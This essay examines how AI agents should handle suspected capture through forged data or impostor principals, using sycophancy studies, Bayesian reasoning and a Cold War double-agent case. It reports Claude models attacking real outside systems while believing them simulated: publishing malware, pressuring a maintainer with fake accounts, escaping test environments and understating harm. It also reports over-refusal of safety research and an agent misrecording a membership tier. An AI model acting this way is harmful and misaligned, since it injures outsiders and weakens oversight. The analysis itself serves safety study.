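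The desire to please doesn't seem to explain most of this. Models gave way to the user about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer. When the user and an apparently credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers followed the source more often than the user. A captured agent might therefore side with the fraudster's official-looking database against its principal. But a user who said that a lookup tool had returned the answer moved most models nearly as much as the tool itself did, so an impostor could sway an agent by saying the same.

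Instructing models to resist users also reduced their trust in credible sources, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.87 across the leading models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also found that switching off 1,000 weights linked to sycophancy in two small models made them less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. A developer who measures only how rarely a model gives way may be making it resist good corrections too.

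Bayes' rule is a better target, and *BASIL* (2025) compares models' changes of belief with it. Pressure from the user made the error worse when a model's confidence in a claim was already too high for the evidence. When a model had changed its confidence too little, the same pressure usually moved it closer to the right probability, though only by accident. An agent seldom has the numbers the rule requires, but the rule shows that an agent can err either by giving way or by holding firm.

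A principal who repeats a report without adding anything gives the agent no new evidence. If counting the manager's report once multiplies the odds by 20, counting it three times would wrongly multiply them by 8,000. In *KC-Bench* (2026), some models correctly worked out from a database that a telephone number was no longer in use, but models including GPT-5.1 used it anyway when a simulated user kept insisting on it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline agent that looked up a customer and found a regular membership. The customer insisted on being a Gold member, and the agent then wrote "Gold member" in its note to a human colleague. The benchmark counted the run as a success because it checked only that the agent had looked up the record and left the database unchanged.

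More recent results are better. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, from November 2026, tested agents on requests with and without a checkable claim, such as that nothing depended on the record in question. When a search result showed that something did depend on it, 27 agents acted in about two-thirds of runs without the claim and fewer than a third of runs with it.

The claim seems to have led these agents to check it against the record. That is the right habit in ordinary work, but it fails under capture because the agent would be comparing a true report with a forged record.

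Models also respond to features of a report that have little to do with its strength. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open-weight models a written summary and a series of measurements that pointed to opposite conclusions. Qwen3 models tended to follow the numbers, while Llama and Mistral relied more on the text. Nearly all did better when the correct source came last, and they followed the more recent source more consistently than the one marked as reliable. An agent might therefore follow a manager's remark over the data just because the remark came later.

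A wrong report is more persuasive when it comes with reasons. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), the most damaging suggestions included a mistaken justification written by another model. Some of the strongest models, including DeepSeek V3.2, became highly vulnerable, and reasoning step by step gave no clear protection. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that with reasoning switched on, a user's mistaken belief turned 56.1% of Qwen's initially uncertain answers, and 39.8% of Doubao's, into wrong answers that matched the belief.

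### The defector who exposed a captured network

On 6 June 1987, Major Florentino Aspillaga Lombard of Cuban intelligence drove an embassy car from Czechoslovakia to Vienna and gave himself up to American diplomats. Anderson and Van Atta report in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* that he told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s was a double agent loyal to Fidel Castro. The CIA had passed the double agents' fabricated information on to Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan. Reuters' *Fidel Castro, spy master, bedeviled U.S* (2012), citing a book by a former CIA analyst, puts the number of double agents at four dozen over almost three decades.

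Aspillaga was an outside informant rather than the CIA's principal, but the CIA faced the same problem of weighing one report against many that contradicted it. A spy agency working against a capable rival should start with a high prior probability of capture. If the CIA had put it at one in five, its agents' reports could have favoured any claim Cuba wanted it to believe by at most 5 to 1. If the CIA had started at even odds on that claim, those reports and a contrary report with a likelihood ratio of 20 would together have left the claim with at most a 20% chance of being true.

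The CIA also had to consider that Cuba might have sent Aspillaga to make it abandon genuine agents. In 1987 the Miami Herald quoted a former American counter-intelligence official who thought Aspillaga sounded more like a security guard than a senior intelligence officer. The official compared him to Anatoly Golitsyn, a Soviet defector who claimed there were moles in Western agencies. Golitsyn's claims were often unsupported, which led some people to accuse him of spreading disinformation for the KGB.

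Aspillaga gave the CIA details it could check. He said he had taken part in at least 55 operations against the agency, and Anderson and Van Atta report that he supplied enough names and dates to convince their CIA sources. The names were especially good evidence because if a Cuban officer could identify the CIA's secret recruits, Cuban intelligence knew about them. The CIA could then no longer rely on those recruits, even if some were not doubles.

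Cuba then supplied confirmation. On 6 July its state television began a series about CIA spying, with film of American diplomats visiting secret drop-off points. Ten self-described double agents later told reporters how they had fooled the CIA, some for many years (Los Angeles Times, *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim*). Time reported in August 1987 that Castro was willing to expose them because Aspillaga, by talking to the CIA, had already blown their cover. Ten such accounts can't prove that nearly all the other agents were doubles too, but they made it much harder to dismiss Aspillaga as a plant.

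### Changing a belief or making a check

A single report should overturn the agent's conclusion only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the odds the data have established. With even prior odds and a 1% prior probability of capture, the ratio must exceed 100. A friend-of-a-friend story won't reach that. The manager's own account of paying this supplier and opening an empty crate might, if the agent has confirmed that the message is genuine. If only one sound supplier in 1,000 would prompt such an account and every unsound one would, the ratio is 1,000, and the chance that the supplier is sound falls to 9%.

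A report can justify a check even when the supplier is still probably sound. Suppose the order is worth $50,000 and the manufacturer would lose all of it to a fraudster. After the colleague's story, the supplier has a 17% chance of being unsound, so the expected loss is about $8,300. With the lower capture prior, the chance is 2% and the expected loss is about $1,000. Looking the firm up in the company register costs far less than either. The agent may have better options than a single check, depending on what it stands to lose. But a report that merely fits the failure rate already in the data hardly changes the odds, so it shouldn't trigger a special check.

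The check has to use an independent channel because the captured data are already close to their cap. In the earlier example, the register lacked 0.5% of genuine suppliers and 95% of invented ones. Assuming that an unsound supplier here would be an invented one, the 83% probability of soundness that remained after the colleague's story falls to about 3% if the firm is missing from the register and rises to 99% if it is listed.

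## What should an agent do when it suspects capture?

Most alarms about rare events are false. Suppose one supplier check in 10,000 takes place under capture, and the purchasing agent has a test that goes off in 99% of captured checks and 1% of honest ones. In a million checks, 100 take place under capture, and the test catches 99 of them. It also goes off in 9,999 of the 999,900 honest checks. After one alarm, the probability of capture is therefore 99 in 10,098, or about 1%.

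An alarm from a second, independent test multiplies the odds of capture by 99 again, raising the probability to about 50%. A third raises it to about 99%. But if half of the first test's false alarms come from an out-of-date trade directory that always sets off the second test too, two alarms raise the probability to only about 2%.

A false alarm rate near 1% is realistic. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI finding that 0.76% of a model's internal deployment traffic showed signs that it thought it was in a simulation. At that false alarm rate, if one in 10,000 seemingly real tasks were a simulation and the model noticed every one, only about 1.3% of its suspicions would be correct.

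### Why a pause can be right at 1%

If a pause does 1 unit of harm and an irreversible mistake does 1,000, the agent should pause whenever the probability of capture exceeds 1 in 1,000.

| Independent alarms | Probability of capture | Expected loss from acting |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1% | 9.8 |
| 2 | 49.5% | 495 |
| 3 | 99% | 990 |

After one alarm, the supplier is almost certainly honest, but going ahead still leads to nearly ten times as much loss on average as pausing. After two alarms, the agent can justify a response that loses hundreds of units.

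Pausing is worthwhile only if the follow-up check exposes fraud often enough. Across a million supplier checks, pausing at every first alarm costs 10,098 units and could prevent 99 losses worth 99,000 units in total. If the follow-up check exposed the fraud only one time in ten, the pauses would cost slightly more than they saved.

### Models that took the real world for a simulation

An agent that suspects its surroundings are false can also become less careful. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Two of the models mistook real surroundings for false ones, the opposite of a captured agent's mistake, and used that belief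 to justify attacking strangers' systems.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and then entered a security company's live database. An internal research model broke into another organisation's system and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's, and deleted a user's account. An early version of Opus 4.6 entered a stranger's system after trying to abandon its task.

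Anthropic showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the results as part of a simulation and otherwise ignored whether the system was real.

The researchers once asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. With the costs used above, even 1% was ten times the threshold for pausing. In 56% of the cases where it had admitted that harm was possible, it responded to the same challenge by saying it was certain there was none. It stopped or scaled back in 7%.

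Stronger evidence changed the model's statements more than its actions. When signs of a real system were added at the point where it chose its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went beyond its test environment stayed at about 45%. It abandoned the original route only when a tool result explicitly identified the host as being on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

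### The AISI replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

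Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this run in a simulator. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

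The programmer Simon Willison found the original outcome "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had switched on internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking. That explains how the model could reach strangers, but not why it carried on after learning that they were strangers. The evidence comes from models told to hack something, so it is less relevant to a purchasing agent. But Anthropic also gave models ordinary software tasks that they couldn't finish inside their test environment, and Mythos 5 tried to break out in about 60% of runs.

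### Five responses, from mildest to strongest

The agent can first look for an independent channel, such as the company register. This takes little effort, and it is the only response that can settle the question. But the request may alert the fraudster, and the agent may misread the answer. The internal research model used about 50,000 tokens, or word fragments, testing whether its internet connection was real, and reached the wrong conclusion. A separate copy of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to be signs of a real system, while the original run judged only 31% to be. An agent could therefore ask a fresh copy to read the evidence without telling it what the task needs the evidence to show. This may reduce bias, though a good forgery would fool both copies.

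While it checks, the agent can delay any action it can't undo. It can compare quotes and draft the order but hold the payment. Delay keeps every option open unless there is a real deadline, and fraudsters often invent deadlines. The hold works best right before the irreversible step. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three of its own turns came in between. The manufacturer would do better to build the hold into its payment software than to rely on an instruction given that morning.

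If the doubt persists, the agent can continue working from the last state it trusts, for example by buying from the old supplier and restoring its notes from before the search. But that state may be out of date or already contain the error. Mythos 5's summary of its own work called real people "personas", so restarting from that summary would have brought the mistake back.

Telling the principal brings in someone who may know more and has the authority to decide. The agent has to send the warning outside the suspect channels, for example by calling a telephone number agreed beforehand, because a fraudster who controls the agent's email can delete the warning or answer it in the principal's place. If the agent sends too many warnings, the principal will learn to ignore them. For example, an agent that makes 100 checks a day might have one false alarm a day and one real capture every 100 days.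 It could put single alarms in a daily list and telephone only after two independent alarms. About half of those calls would concern a real capture.

The agent should send the evidence along with its opinion, because its report may understate its doubts. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers that researchers described as private notes, but in only 13% of ordinary ones.

Stopping limits the damage when the agent can trust nothing, but it also abandons legitimate work, and halting a half-finished job can be dangerous. The designer has to provide a working way to stop. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abort when its target became unreachable, but the command failed, and the model tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model ended the task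 in every replay that started just after its target disappeared, and in 40% of those that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real.

### When suspicion is what the adversary wants

An adversary who can't make the agent buy from a fraudster may settle for stopping it from buying from anyone. This can work well, as search agents have already refused to answer when forged pages contradicted genuine ones.

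Planted alarms also weaken the test. If a rival firm sets off the agent's alarm in 5% of honest checks, the false alarm rate rises from 1% to about 6%, and the probability of capture given an alarm is only 0.16%. Pausing is still barely worthwhile, because the expected loss from acting is 1.6 units. If the rival can set off the alarm in 10% of honest checks, the expected loss falls to 0.9 units and the agent should stop pausing for that alarm. The fraudster can then set it off without making the agent pause. Ignoring the alarm is therefore a poor long-term solution, and the manufacturer should replace it with one that outsiders can't trigger so easily.

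The agent can limit the harm in the meantime by capping the checks it makes on each suspicion, for example at one register search and one telephone call. If those checks are inconclusive, it should fall back on a default that the adversary didn't choose, such as the old supplier, rather than the rival named in all the warnings.

Caution can also make an agent less useful in ordinary work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that some models often refused legitimate safety research. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it could not finish and one without them. It released the version trained without them, partly because staff found it much more usable and weak evidence suggested that the tasks made models lazy. The company now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and doubts that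 they caused much laziness.

### When no correction can get through

An agent that treats every correction as part of the deception can't be corrected. If the register confirms the supplier, the agent concludes that the fraudster forged the register. If the manager vouches for the supplier, it concludes that someone is impersonating the manager.

Probability theory rules this out. For any piece of evidence $E$,

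$$P(C)=P(C\mid E)\,P(E)+P(C\mid\text{not }E)\,P(\text{not }E).$$

An agent's current probability of capture is an average of the probabilities it would assign after seeing $E$ and after not seeing $E$, so if one result would raise the probability, the other must lower it. An agent that would become more suspicious whether or not the register listed the supplier has made a mistake. It can catch the mistake by writing down how each result would change its estimate before it checks the register.

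Mythos 5 would have benefited from this discipline. Järviniemi and colleagues asked it and other models whether the maintainer was real, and found 15 kinds of invalid argument in their answers, all of them for the maintainer being simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the researchers didn't count the file as evidence either way. In about 1% of answers, the model argued that several websites agreeing on the date showed that the simulation was well built. Real websites agree on the date, and those in a poorly built simulation might not, so the agreement was slight evidence against a simulation.

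Several things should lower suspicion:

- A test that would probably have gone off under capture stays quiet. With the test used above, one quiet result after one alarm returns the probability to 1 in 10,000, provided the adversary can't silence the test.
- An independent channel confirms an innocent explanation, as when the register shows that the missing firm changed its name in March.
- Something happens that the fraudster couldn't afford to arrange, such as the delivery of the whole order before payment.

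The agent shouldn't count reassurance from the suspect website, or the time it has already invested, as evidence. The longer Mythos 5 continued its attack in the replays, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed the tool results from those 25 runs and found that they suggested the maintainer was real in 18 runs and simulated in one.

An order to stop needs less proof than an order to proceed. With the same costs, an agent should ignore a stop order only if the chance that it is genuine and justified is below 1 in 1,000. A forger could exploit this to cause delays, so the agent should confirm the order by the agreed route while it waits. The agent can obey a stop order without believing the reason given for it.

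### Acting acceptably either way

The incidents suggest that an agent that can't tell whether its surroundings are real should do only what would be acceptable in either case. Publishing a malicious package is harmless in a sealed simulation but harmful outside one, so Mythos 5 should not have done it, whether it put the chance that its surroundings were real at 5%, 1% or any other figure it could honestly have reached. Souly and colleagues found that the models they tested couldn't reliably distinguish simulated runs from real deployment data, which supports the premise that an agent may be unable to tell.

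The rule doesn't cover every failure. Opus 4.7 usually said that its target was a real company, but it also assumed that it had permission to attack. Adding a registration record that made the company look more real barely changed how often the model interfered (67% instead of 69%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. An agent therefore also has to ask who authorised the act. It can still take part in legitimate hacking exercises if the organisers name the permitted targets, which they hadn't done in these four cases.

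It is also unclear whether newer models follow the rule. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after saying that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, but they relied on a kind of judgement that had been wrong before. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that newer Claude models attacked less, but these models more often suspected they were being tested. If they attacked less because of that suspicion, they may behave differently outside tests.

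The strict rule can be expensive. Suppose the manufacturer's production line has stopped for lack of valves and is losing $10,000 a day. Only the new supplier has them in stock, for $50,000, and a proper check takes a day. The agent has had one alarm, so the probability of fraud is about 1% and the expected loss from paying is $500. Because the rule treats paying a fraudster as unacceptable, the agent must wait, losing $10,000 to avoid an expected loss of $500. If it applied the rule consistently, it could never pay a new supplier in advance, since it can never quite rule out fraud.

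Here the agent should give the figures to the manufacturer, which may choose to risk its own money. After two independent alarms, the expected loss is about $25,000, and waiting costs less. The software maintainer in the AISI incident had not accepted any such risk, and neither Mythos 5 nor its operators could accept it for them. The agent should therefore apply the rule strictly when outsiders would be harmed, and compare costs instead when the principal would bear the loss and has agreed to do so.

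Sometimes no action is acceptable both when the agent's information is real and when it is forged. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and its gauges show a dangerous rise in pressure. Opening a vent wastes $20,000 of product, but leaving it shut causes $1 million of damage if the readings are true. The agent should open the vent unless it is more than 98% sure that the readings are false, so even two independent warnings that the gauges are wrong wouldn't justify leaving it shut. An attacker who forged the readings fifty times could then cost the owner as much as one real accident. A separate pressure gauge that the attacker can't reach would cost far less than that.
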